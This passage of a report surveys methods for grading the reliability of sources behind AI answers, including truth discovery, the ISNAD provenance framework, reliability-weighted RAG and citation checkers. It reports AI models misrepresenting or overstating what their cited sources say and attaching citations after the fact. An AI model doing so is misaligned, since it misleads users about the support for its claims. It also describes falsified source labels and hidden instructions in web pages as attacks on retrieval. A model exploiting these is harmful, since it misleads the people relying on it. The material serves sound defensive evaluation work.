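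The method therefore has to jointly estimate which answers are right, how accurate each source is, and which sources copy from which others. It repeatedly updates each estimate in turn, as TruthFinder does with sites and claims. When it counts votes for an answer, it discounts each source's vote by the probability that the source copied the answer. A source that is 95% likely to be a copier of this kind keeps 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24% of its vote.

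On bookshop listings, again with 100 checked books, simple voting was right 71% of the time and the fullest version of the method 89%. That version also accounts for source accuracy and similar spellings, so the whole gain can't be attributed to copying detection. Detecting copying would still be useful inside a company. If a wiki page and a colleague's summary both give the same unusual wrong notice period, one may have been copied from the other, so the summary does little to confirm the page.

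### Separating the source's errors from the reader's

Software that reads the sources can also introduce errors. A contract may correctly specify 60 days, but the program that converts the scan may misread it as 80. If the scoring method uses only the program's output, it will attribute the error to the contract.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google addressed this problem across the web. Programs called extractors had read billions of statements from web pages, such as a person's nationality, but often misread the pages. The researchers' model separates whether a page makes a statement from whether the statement is true. It estimates both at the same time as the accuracy of each page and the quality of each extractor.

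The model can separate extraction errors from errors on the page because several extractors read the same page. Suppose that each of five extractors picks up 80% of the statements a page makes and wrongly reports 10% of the candidate statements the page doesn't make. An extractor that reports a statement multiplies the odds that the page makes it by 0.8/0.1 = 8. One that doesn't report it multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If only one of the five reports the statement, the odds fall to about a fiftieth of their original value, so the model mostly attributes the report to an extraction error. If four of the five report it, the odds rise about 900 times, so if the statement is false, the model lowers its trust in the page.

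The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages. They manually checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked high on PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score. Popularity was evidently not the same as accuracy. However, checking 100 high-scoring sites gives little information about how many good sites the method scored too low.

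A company can copy this design only if it has more than one text-recognition program. With a single program, a misread contract and a contract that contains an error produce the same data, and someone has to look at the scan to tell which it is.

### A traced value can still be false

In an example from Dai and colleagues, a provider falsely announces that a small company has won a big contract. A stock analyst passes on a forecast based on the news, and investors buy the shares. Digital signatures could prove that nobody altered the announcement in transit, and lineage could fully trace the forecast back to it, but the announcement would still be false.

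Where-provenance can likewise point to the exact clause in the draft that says 60 days, but not to the contract that replaced the draft. Provenance records for AI agents have the same limit.

A query could look for the later contract by asking for contracts that have no newer version. Its result then depends on the absence of a row, and lineage systems record that dependence differently. Under the definition that Cui and Widom use, the lineage includes the whole table of newer versions, because the query had to search all of it. Trio's lineage, as Cheney and colleagues describe it, includes only the contract's row. The longer record at least directs a reviewer to the table of newer versions. But if nobody entered the new contract there, both records will look complete, and the reviewer will learn of it only by asking the supplier or the colleague who signed it.

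## How can an AI output be given a source grade?

A database can trace a result to the exact rows it came from because a query copies and combines rows by fixed rules. But a language model writes new sentences, and the text alone doesn't show which documents shaped them. To grade an answer by its origins, a company has to split it into claims, link each claim to the documents and processing steps behind it, grade those documents and steps, combine the grades, and decide what to do with the claim.

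Raja's ISNAD framework sets out rules for giving AI outputs a source grade, based on hadith scholarship. Hadith are statements attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, which were passed on through ever longer chains of people after his death in 632. Scholars recorded each statement's full chain, called its isnad, and kept files on how accurate and honest each person in it was. ISNAD keeps similar records on documents, software and AI models. Raja designed it for knowledge bases that models compile from documents in advance, but most of its rules also suit an assistant that uses RAG.

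### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose an employee asks how to end a supply contract. The assistant answers that the company must give 60 days' notice and pay a €5,000 fee if it leaves in the first year. The notice period came from the signed contract and the fee from a colleague's summary, so a single grade for the whole answer would misrepresent one of the claims. If each claim has its own grade, a reviewer can see that the fee is the one to check.

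The routing rule still needs one score per answer if the company releases or holds whole answers. The lowest claim grade is a reasonable choice, because one wrong claim makes the answer wrong.

Splitting can introduce errors. If a language model drops "in the first year" while splitting, a true claim about the fee becomes false. ISNAD also assumes that every claim is either true or false. It has no rule for deciding whether a single estimate contradicts a range, so it can't determine whether a sales forecast of €2 million conflicts with one of €1.8–2.3 million.

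### Linking each claim to its origins

For each claim, ISNAD stores a chain, an ordered list from the original source to the point where the user receives it. Each entry includes a time and a version. For the notice period, the chain might contain the signed contract, the program that converted the scan into text, the search step and the assistant's model.

A chain with a missing step can't be graded higher than weak, however good the recorded steps are, because the missing step could have changed anything. For example, someone may have pasted the clause into a spreadsheet and rounded the numbers.

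AI agents make the chain longer, because one agent may search the files and save a note that another agent later reads as fact. Raja points to PROV-AGENT, an extension of the W3C's provenance model that records such interactions. It can show which agent wrote the note and what that agent had read, but it doesn't grade the agents. ISNAD adds those grades. Companies should log each step as it happens, as in eager tracing in databases.

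*From OCR to Analysis* (Guo and Wei, 2026) describes how to record each correction to text that software has read from scanned historical documents. The record includes the position of the change, the original and corrected text, the type of edit, and whether a rule, a model or a person made it. It can also include a confidence score and a review status. In the paper's example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74, and nobody has approved the change. A reviewer who doubts a name can find the correction behind it. However, the score is a form of model confidence, and Guo and Wei warn that scores from different tools are not comparable.

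A company also needs to know which retrieved passages shaped the answer. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang et al., 2025) estimates this by leaving sentences out. The model first answers from a full document, then again from random selections of its sentences. A sentence's score is the average amount by which including it brings the answer closer to the original one. If the model can produce "60 days" only when clause 14 is included, that clause gets a high score, while a sentence about parking gets a score near zero.

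This method needs many extra calls to the model, and it measures influence rather than truth.

### Grading each link

ISNAD keeps a register of grades for its narrators, meaning the sources, programs, models and people in a chain. The grades are reliable, acceptable, weak and rejected, and new narrators start ungraded. Operators add a numerical error rate only where they have data to support one. They raise or lower grades using tests, checks of released claims, reviewers' verdicts, and cases where other sources confirm or contradict a narrator. Raja leaves the exact thresholds to each operator.

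The register covers both precision, which is how rarely a narrator makes honest mistakes, and integrity, which is how well it resists manipulation. A program that copies web pages perfectly has high precision, but its integrity is low if it also passes on hidden instructions that an attacker placed in a page. An error rate measured on ordinary pages would not reveal this weakness.

Each grade applies to one narrator in one domain. Hadith scholars graded people this way too, and might consider someone precise in law but unreliable in history. However, separate grades for each domain leave less evidence for each grade. With eight narrators and five domains, a company has 40 grades to maintain, and a rarely used program may never get enough checks to be graded, as happened with one scraper in Raja's test. Even ten checks are not many, since a program that is wrong 20% of the time has an 11%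 chance of passing all ten.

A new version of a model counts as a new narrator, so it stays ungraded until someone tests it, like a source graded F in the Admiralty Code. Raja also recommends regular retesting, because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming the version.

A company that starts with an empty register has to send many claims to review. It can begin with provisional grades based on a model's benchmark scores, a publisher's reputation or a program's test results, but a benchmark may have little in common with the questions employees ask.

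### Combining the grades

A chain's grade is the lowest grade of any narrator in it. If the scanning program often misreads digits, even an excellent model at the end of the chain can't reliably recover the right number.

This weakest-link rule is easy to explain, but it can rank chains in the wrong order. Suppose one chain has four steps that are each right 95% of the time, and another has one step at 90% and three at 99.9%. The weakest-link rule prefers the first chain. If the errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the first chain gives a correct claim 81% of the time and the second 90%. A company that has measured how often each step is right would do better to multiply those rates. Raja uses the coarser grades because he considers exact figures misleading when they rest on little data.

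ISNAD relaxes the rule for steps that write new text. Extraction and summarising can only lose or corrupt information, so the strict minimum applies to them. A model that writes an answer may repair an earlier fault, for example by reading "6O days", with a letter O, as "60 days". Such a step can raise the chain's grade, but only up to the model's own grade and only if other evidence supports the repair. It can always lower the grade, because the model may replace what the document says with something it remembers from training.

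In ISNAD, support from independent chains can also raise a claim's grade. At least one of those chains must meet a minimum grade, so weak chains alone can't produce a strong grade. Additional support can't raise a claim above the top grade.

Independent chains must have no narrator in common. ISNAD's software also checks whether they share an original source or a family of models, since related models may make the same mistakes. No claim could qualify at a company with one assistant, because every chain would end in the same model. The company could use a model from another family for the second chain, or apply the rule only to the steps before the assistant. The second option is cheaper, but it would not protect against the assistant misreading both documents in the same way.

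### Serve, review or quarantine

ISNAD checks the content separately from the chain, much as the Admiralty Code separates the number from the letter. A program compares the new claim with those already in the knowledge base and labels it as consistent with them, in conflict with at least one, or undetermined. The results for the chain and the content together determine what happens to the claim.

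| Chain | Consistent | Contradiction | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all narrators reliable | Serve | Human review | Serve with a caveat |
| Good: complete, but a narrator is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat and seek corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Weak: a weak narrator or a gap | Hold and seek corroboration | Quarantine | Hold for review |
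| Rejected: a rejected narrator | Reject and quarantine the narrator | Reject and quarantine the narrator | Reject and quarantine the narrator |

Raja illustrates the table with a physics textbook's claim that the momentum of a photon is p = h/λ, where h is Planck's constant and λ is the wavelength. The textbook has a trusted publisher, and the program that extracted its text has a high grade. The model that analysed the text and wrote the new page is ungraded because its version changed recently. The chain is complete, so it counts as good.

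The content check then finds an existing page that gives momentum as p = mv, mass times velocity, without saying when that formula applies. Because the new claim has a good chain but contradicts this page, the system sends it to a reviewer and doesn't serve it in the meantime. The reviewer recognises that both formulas are right, one in classical physics and the other in quantum physics, and adds this to both pages. ISNAD records the decision with both claims and counts it as evidence towards the model's grade. Later users get the corrected pages, so nobody has to settle the same contradiction again.

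Raja considers a contradiction from a sound chain, which resembles an A5 report in the Admiralty Code, the most valuable case to review. The treatment of weak chains is riskier. If an email with a low grade correctly reports that a supplier has changed its terms, it will contradict the old contract, and the table will quarantine it. This could repeat the mistake made with the South Korean warnings, unless someone regularly reviews the quarantined claims.

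The company also can't directly use the table to select 200 answers for review, because the number selected depends on how many claims fall into each cell. In Raja's test, ISNAD could release only a small share of claims because the content check so often failed to reach a verdict. A company with a fixed review budget would have to rank the claims within the cells.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

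Checking sources by hand takes time. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply truth discovery to RAG, estimating reliability from how often sources agree. Their system, Reliability-Aware RAG, gives a model the same question once for each source, with only that source's documents. The model returns either an answer or "I don't know."

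All sources start with a weight of 1. For each of a set of test questions, the system adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A source's estimated reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer. The system then calculates new weights,

weight = N × reliability − 1,

where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right a ninth of the time gets 0.

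In one example, six sources are asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two answer November 2018, one answers November 2017, and three give no date. A simple vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give them a combined weight of 1.48. The source for 2017 has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

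Hwang and colleagues tested the system on sources they built from true and false documents. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents on 60% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B with nine sources on Natural Questions, a common question-answering test.

| Bad sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | Estimated weights | Weights from true reliability |
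|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% | 56% |

The estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones, even when bad sources outnumbered good ones by seven to two. This was possible because each bad source picked its false answer at random from nine options, so they rarely agreed with each other. If all seven had copied the same false page, they would have won the votes and received the highest weights.

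The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 18%, 54% and 66%, while fact-checks gave 17%, 61% and 74%. These are good results for claims that many outlets cover, but Hwang and colleagues say specialised topics remain difficult because there are few references to compare. A company's contract is an extreme case. It has only one signed version, and if there are also several drafts and summaries, a majority vote could favour them instead.

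Asking every source separately requires a lot of processing, so the system starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text GPT-4o-mini had to process for each question by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The system uses the vote to choose an answer, not to decide which answers need review. But the winning answer's share of the total weight could serve as a source grade. In the *Shameless* example, this grade would be 4.34 out of 5.82, or 75%.

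### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

A company whose staff check 200 answers a week can use their verdicts to grade the sources behind those answers. These verdicts are better evidence than agreement between documents. In Lu and colleagues' system, a source gains points when one of its documents helps produce a correct answer and loses points when the answer is wrong. The number of points depends on how much the document contributed. If the answer has no basis in the retrieved documents, the source's reliability score stays the same. With six simulated sources of varying quality, the system performed 10.7% better than one that ignored their reliability.

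The total also depends on how often the system uses a source. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, a source with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 20, while a source with ten right answers and no wrong ones scores only 10. A company that wants to know how often a source is right should store both counts and divide the number of right answers by the total number of answers.

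Reviewers will still never reach most of the files. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend a few verdicts to many documents. Their method links documents that come from the same source or support each other, and also links those that contradict each other. It then looks for trust scores between 0 and 1 that make this total as small as possible:

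sum over supporting pairs of w × (a − b)²

\+ sum over contradicting pairs of w × (a + b − 1)²

\+ λ × sum over documents with feedback of (a − y)².

The scores of two linked documents are a and b, and w is the confidence in the link. The feedback value y is close to 1 for a document that people marked as reliable and close to 0 for one they marked as unreliable. The parameter λ sets how much feedback counts. Documents that support each other therefore get similar scores, and those that contradict each other get scores that add up to about 1.

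Suppose a draft contradicts the signed contract, and a wiki page agrees with the draft. If a reviewer marks the contract as reliable, the scores that fit best are 1 for the contract and 0 for both the draft and the wiki page. The wiki page gets a low score although nobody rated it or compared it with the contract. Without the reviewer's rating, scores of 0 for the contract and 1 for the other two would fit equally well, because the links show only which documents agree or disagree.

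The formula works less well when two false documents contradict each other. Suppose the signed contract gives 60 days, one old draft gives 30 and another gives 90. Each pair of scores should add up to 1, but the two drafts' scores can't if both are 0. With w, λ and y all set to 1, the best compromise gives each draft 0.43 and lowers the signed contract's score to 0.71, even though a reviewer has approved it.

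Li and Chen tested the method on three sets of questions, adding false documents for half the questions and simulating feedback on 30% of all documents. The share of true documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. On two of the three sets, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 31% with ordinary RAG, 36% when the feedback affected only the rated documents, and 49% when it spread through the links.

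Some of that gain came from how they built the test. For those two sets, they simulated the sources and never put true and false documents in the same one, so a shared source was a stronger clue than it would be in practice. When they removed the links between documents from the same source and kept only those based on the text, accuracy was 44%, which is probably a fairer estimate. On one of the sets, the method still beat the version without feedback when 40% of the feedback labels were wrong.

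### Can a language model grade the sources?

Cross-checking and feedback both take time to set up, so an operator may want to ask a language model which sources are reliable. News outlets are a good test of its answers, because organisations such as NewsGuard have experts who rate them against published criteria. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* found that different sets of ratings largely agree, so they are a reasonable standard of comparison.

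In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the home pages of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85–97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly marked about a third of these as unreliable. The models made this error more often with outlets on the political right than with those in the centre or on the left. If a company used such grades to decide which answers to send to reviewers, the reviewers would spend time on many sound answers, and more often on those drawn from right-leaning outlets.

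The models could often grade an outlet without seeing its home page. Given only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 0.86 when it also saw the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the page. The models had evidently learned much about the outlets' reputations in training. A company's internal files have no public reputation, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would grade them.

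Models can also be too generous. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gave health messages higher scores than human experts did. Because models can err in either direction, an operator needs to compare a sample of a model's ratings with experts' ratings in the same field. Sometimes it is better for a model not to give a rating. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that larger models more often refused to rate an outlet for lack of information, which is comparable to giving it an F.

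A model may grade sources even when it isn't asked to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and organisations, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this order. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models gave the opposite preference to the one they showed when choosing between facts in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's rating of a source may therefore not match how much that source influences its answers.

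Labels can have this effect even when the opinions they are attached to are uninformative on average. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models changed their answers much more when such opinions were attributed to human experts than when they were attributed to friends or other models.

If a model assigns the grades, the company is again relying on a model's judgement, which it adopted source grades to avoid. But grades for documents are easier to check than confidence scores for answers. A company with 300 important files can have staff check every grade, while its assistant produces about 52,000 answers a year. Checking is worthwhile because a wrong grade affects every answer that uses the file.

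### When a source's reliability changes

A source can also become less reliable after someone has graded it. In a 2024 US Army report, *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models*, Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues tested whether a model could follow such a change. They gave BLOOM, an open model from 2022, 30 days of a fictional weatherman's forecasts and told it whether each was right. In some versions, his accuracy changed on day 16. The model then had to complete a sentence about his forecast for day 31 and whether it was correct.

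BLOOM handled the simplest change in the weatherman's reliability. When he was always right for 15 days and then always wrong, it continued with wrong forecasts. But when the researchers asked what he "most likely" said, all 20 of its completions for this pattern had him forecasting correctly. It also did badly at following two weathermen at once.

The researchers then asked whether he would correctly predict the winner of a baseball game. If all his weather forecasts had been right, BLOOM continued with a correct prediction. If any had been wrong, it always made his baseball prediction wrong, even when two thirds of the forecasts had been right. Poor weather forecasts are a reason to doubt his baseball prediction, but not to be certain it will be wrong.

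BLOOM is far behind current models, and 20 runs for each pattern is a small sample, so these failures may no longer occur. A company doesn't need a language model for this task anyway. A program can count the weatherman's correct forecasts and find that he was right on 15 of 30 days but on none of the last 15. The operator only has to choose how far back to count. A shorter period reveals a change sooner, but the estimate depends on fewer cases.

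### Claims from the model's memory

Some claims have no retrieved source, because the search found nothing useful or the model answered from its training. The program first has to recognise these claims. Hwang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B irrelevant documents and told it to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. It did so only about half the time. In 26% of cases it gave the correct answer anyway, and in 23% it made something up.

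Without a check, the irrelevant source would get credit for answers that came from the model's memory. Hwang and colleagues therefore use another program to test whether the documents support each answer, and replace unsupported ones with "I don't know". This raised the share of "I don't know" answers to 91%. A company could instead keep the unsupported answers and grade them by the model's track record.

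In ISNAD, a narrator can be the origin of a claim, so the chain for an answer drawn from the model's training could consist of the model alone. The answer would then take the model's grade in that domain. Under a strict reading of the rule on gaps, the chain would be weak, because nobody recorded which training text the claim came from. The strict reading is safer at first, but it would keep sending answers to review even after the model had built an excellent record.

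Suppose staff have checked 200 answers that the assistant gave from memory, and 150 were right. Every new answer from memory then gets a grade of 75%. This grade distinguishes answers from memory from those based on the signed contract, but it doesn't help reviewers choose which answers from memory to check first. Keeping a separate record for each topic helps if accuracy varies by topic. If the assistant was right on 95 of 100 questions about company law and 55 of 100 about tax, reviewers should start with the tax answers.

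Some tools search a model's training data for passages that match its output. This requires access to that data, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. A matching passage also doesn't prove that the model learned the claim there, since the same sentence may appear on thousands of pages. Other methods estimate how much particular training examples influenced an output. In either case, the company would have to grade the pages it found before using them to grade the answer.

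## When do source grades mislead?

Suppose half of a company's 1,000 weekly answers come from well-kept files and half from neglected ones. Answers from the well-kept files are wrong 2% of the time, those from the neglected files are wrong 15% of the time, and the source grades match these rates exactly. That makes 10 errors a week from the well-kept files and 75 from the neglected ones. If staff review all 500 answers from the neglected files, they catch 75 of the 85 errors but also review 425 correct answers.

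The grades help much less when staff have time for only 100 reviews. All 500 answers from the neglected files have the same grade, so staff can only pick 100 of them at random. This finds about 15 errors, compared with 8 or 9 if they picked at random from the whole week's answers. With the grades, 70 errors still reach users, and the error rate among served answers falls only from 8.5% (with no review) to 7.8%. The grades have a respectable AUROC of 0.71, but if staff review 500 answers or fewer, only about 15% of reviews will find an error.

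Answers can vary a lot in quality even when the preferred source, and therefore its grade, is the same. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters put the same 30 questions to four AI assistants, each asking them to use its own content where possible. Leaving aside sourcing problems, journalists found significant faults in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

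More detailed source records can help. Suppose 100 of the 500 answers from neglected files rely on bad scans and are wrong 43% of the time, while the other 400 are wrong 8% of the time. Staff who know this can review those 100 and catch 43 errors, instead of the 15 they would expect to catch in 100 picked at random. This requires the company to record the quality of each scan and check enough answers of each kind. The answers from bad scans would still all share one grade, so to choose among them staff need a signal that differs from one answer to the next, such as the model's confidence.

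### Reliable documents, unfaithful answers

A model can also misreport a reliable document. The assistant might cite the signed contract for a €5,000 fee that the contract doesn't mention, and the claim would still get the contract's grade. A high source grade therefore doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose.

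Evaluations of citations sometimes don't test whether the sources support the claims they are cited for. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that a clinical AI tool gave in response to 150 prompts. They found no confirmed fabrications, and most of the references were recent and high-impact. But the study did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

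Researchers have found large gaps between what AI models say and what their cited sources support. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, covering about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the responses lacked full support from their sources, and some contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

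In the EBU study, 31% of 2,709 answers had significant sourcing problems. That figure includes answers with no sources or with unverifiable sourcing claims, which were especially common in Gemini. Significant sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers, against 15–24% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. In one case, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. Finding nothing on its website doesn't support that claim, however reliable the broadcaster is.

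Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored the choice of source separately from the answer's faithfulness to it. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums and collected 761,495 citations they could evaluate. A judge model rated whether each sentence reflected the page it cited, whether that type of source suited the subject, and whether the page's purpose suited the question. A personal blog, for example, might be a suitable type of source for cooking but not for medicine. The models misrepresented the page in 30.6% of citations and used an unsuitable type of source in 27.1%.

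Citing a poor source and misrepresenting a source were largely unrelated faults. Of all citations, 22.2% misrepresented a page that had passed both checks on the source. These made up nearly three quarters of the unfaithful citations, about the share one would expect if the choice of source had no bearing on faithfulness. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable type in 30.1% and misrepresented the page in 12.3%. Grades based only on the type of source would therefore favour GPT-5's answers, although it misrepresented its sources more than three times as often as Claude Haiku.

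A grade that includes the model's track record, as in Raja's ISNAD, would correct for this on average. But it would lower all of GPT-5's grades by the same amount and wouldn't show which 42% of citations to check.

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models faithfully cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly did not support the models' claims.

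Newer models still overstate what their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined conclusions that some of the cited evidence supports but that are stronger than the evidence as a whole justifies. In one example, a report called one approach to generating images more promising than another. A paper it cited found that the favoured approach won in human evaluations but scored lower on a standard test.

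To find such cases, the researchers had one program search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search them for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A judge model then rated how overstated each conclusion was, from 1 to 5. Across the four sets of questions, the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher was 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. A conclusion could be this overstated even if every document behind it deserved the highest grade. Some of the overstatement may come from models not reading their sources, since GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

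### Can a program check the citations?

The obvious remedy, comparing each claim with the passage it cites, gives results that depend heavily on the program used. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI outputs. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18% across checkers. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound but disagreed on which to flag.

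The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The strictest checker accepted only 25% of the passages that supported the claim, and GPT-4o accepted 46%. A small model called AttrScore accepted 90%, but it also accepted nearly half of the unsupported claims. High rates of unsupported citations may therefore partly reflect strict checkers, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

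Goo and colleagues propose using people's labels to set the threshold. Suppose staff collect 99 citations that they have judged unsupported, and a checker scores each one for how well the passage supports the claim. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, the company sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.

It then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If new unsupported citations resemble the 99 examples, this rule will catch at least 90% of them on average, even with a mediocre checker, though a worse checker will also flag more sound citations. Before flagging a citation, the method looks for another retrieved passage that supports the claim and, if it finds one, corrects the citation.

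The examples must come from similar material. A threshold set on scientific papers may not work for contracts, so the company would need to label some of its own contracts.

A citation can also pass this check even if the model never used the document. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains, a model may recall an answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. This doesn't matter much for the claim, because a reliable document that supports a claim is evidence for it either way. But the answer should not count toward the document's track record if the model would have given it without the document.

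### Reranking and false labels

Source grades can also affect which documents the model sees. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 120 health documents. Ten of these contained false or misleading medical claims, written to resemble the test questions closely. The system retrieved 15 candidates for each question, reordered them and kept the top five. The new ranking used

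score = similarity to the question × weight for the type of source.

The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with government documents at 0.90 and user-generated text at 0.40. The researchers chose these values instead of estimating them from data. The table gives averages over the ten test questions.

| | Similarity only | With source weights |
|---|---|---|
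| Share of the top five that is relevant (precision at five) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Share of the top five that is adversarial | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Precision improved a lot, but the number of adversarial documents in the 50 top places fell only from 16 to 14. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. On those last two, the weights may have pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources and let false ones move up. The test counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic, regardless of the source, so higher precision doesn't mean the retrieved documents were more accurate. With only ten questions, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

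All ten false documents were honestly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated, but an attacker would have good reason to lie about the source. Suppose a false post has a similarity of 0.90 to the question. With the AI-generated label, it scores 0.27, below the 0.285 of a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of only 0.30. If the attacker labels the post as peer-reviewed, its score rises to 0.855. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon compared honest and falsified labels across the test topics and report that documents with falsified labels were harder to suppress. They leave a fuller test to future work.

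A company can reduce this risk by assigning labels itself. It could label a file "signed contract" only when the file comes from the system that stores signed contracts, regardless of what is written in the text or metadata. Digital signatures can confirm the source of documents from outside. Neither method helps if a trusted author makes a mistake or an attacker takes over a trusted account, so the content still needs checking.

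Reranking can also repeat the mistake made with the South Korean warnings, by keeping a true document with a low grade from the model.

### Curated files or the open web?

A stricter policy lets the assistant use only documents that experts have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this policy with open web search at Evrópuvefur, a public information service on the European Union run by the University of Iceland. Iceland was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU.

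Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 approved articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs scored 449 of the answers on seven criteria and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed answers with a flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
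| If it answered: factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| If it answered: publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The 6% and 35% are not directly comparable because reviewers could flag approved articles only for being out of date, but could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and reviewers most often objected to partisan outlets and opinion pieces.

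The approved articles often lacked the answer, and the model usually reported this instead of guessing. When it answered, its answers were more often publishable than the other method's, but the difference in factual accuracy was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the two methods answered different sets of questions, but it suggests that better sources don't necessarily make answers much more factually accurate.

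Medical tools are a more contested example. According to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, a *Nature Medicine* study found that general assistants such as Gemini and Claude outperformed two tools that draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, accuses the researchers of bias and serious errors in their method.

Reviewers could not detect bad sources from the writing in the web answers. Answers with and without a flagged source did not differ significantly on readability, scope or freedom from made-up content. But reviewers rated answers with a flagged source as publishable 47% of the time, compared with 81% for the other answers. A company that asks reviewers only whether an answer reads well and fits the question would miss most of this problem.

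Asking the model to prefer good sources had little effect. Listing trusted websites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to 21%. An operator who wants to exclude a site should do so in the search software. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives a public body control over what citizens read. They suggest adding the service's own articles to the web search, so the model can use approved material where it exists and still answer other questions.

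A single grade for a whole website can also be too crude. Vísir is a mainstream Icelandic news site that 61% of people in a national survey considered politically independent, yet reviewers flagged it eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, and the site publishes these pieces separately from its news. Grading each section separately would solve this. The EBU study found a similar problem when Gemini answered a question about Musk by quoting a satirical programme from Radio France, a reliable broadcaster.

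### Every source can pass while the answer stays one-sided

An answer can mislead even when every source it cites deserves a high grade, because the assistant may have missed other relevant sources. For example, an employee might ask whether a supplier has performed well, and the assistant might cite three accurate reports from the purchasing department but never open the warehouse's equally reliable records of late deliveries.

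Einarsson and colleagues raise this danger but did not measure it. They recommend that reviewers also judge whether the whole answer is balanced, because flags on individual sources can't show that.

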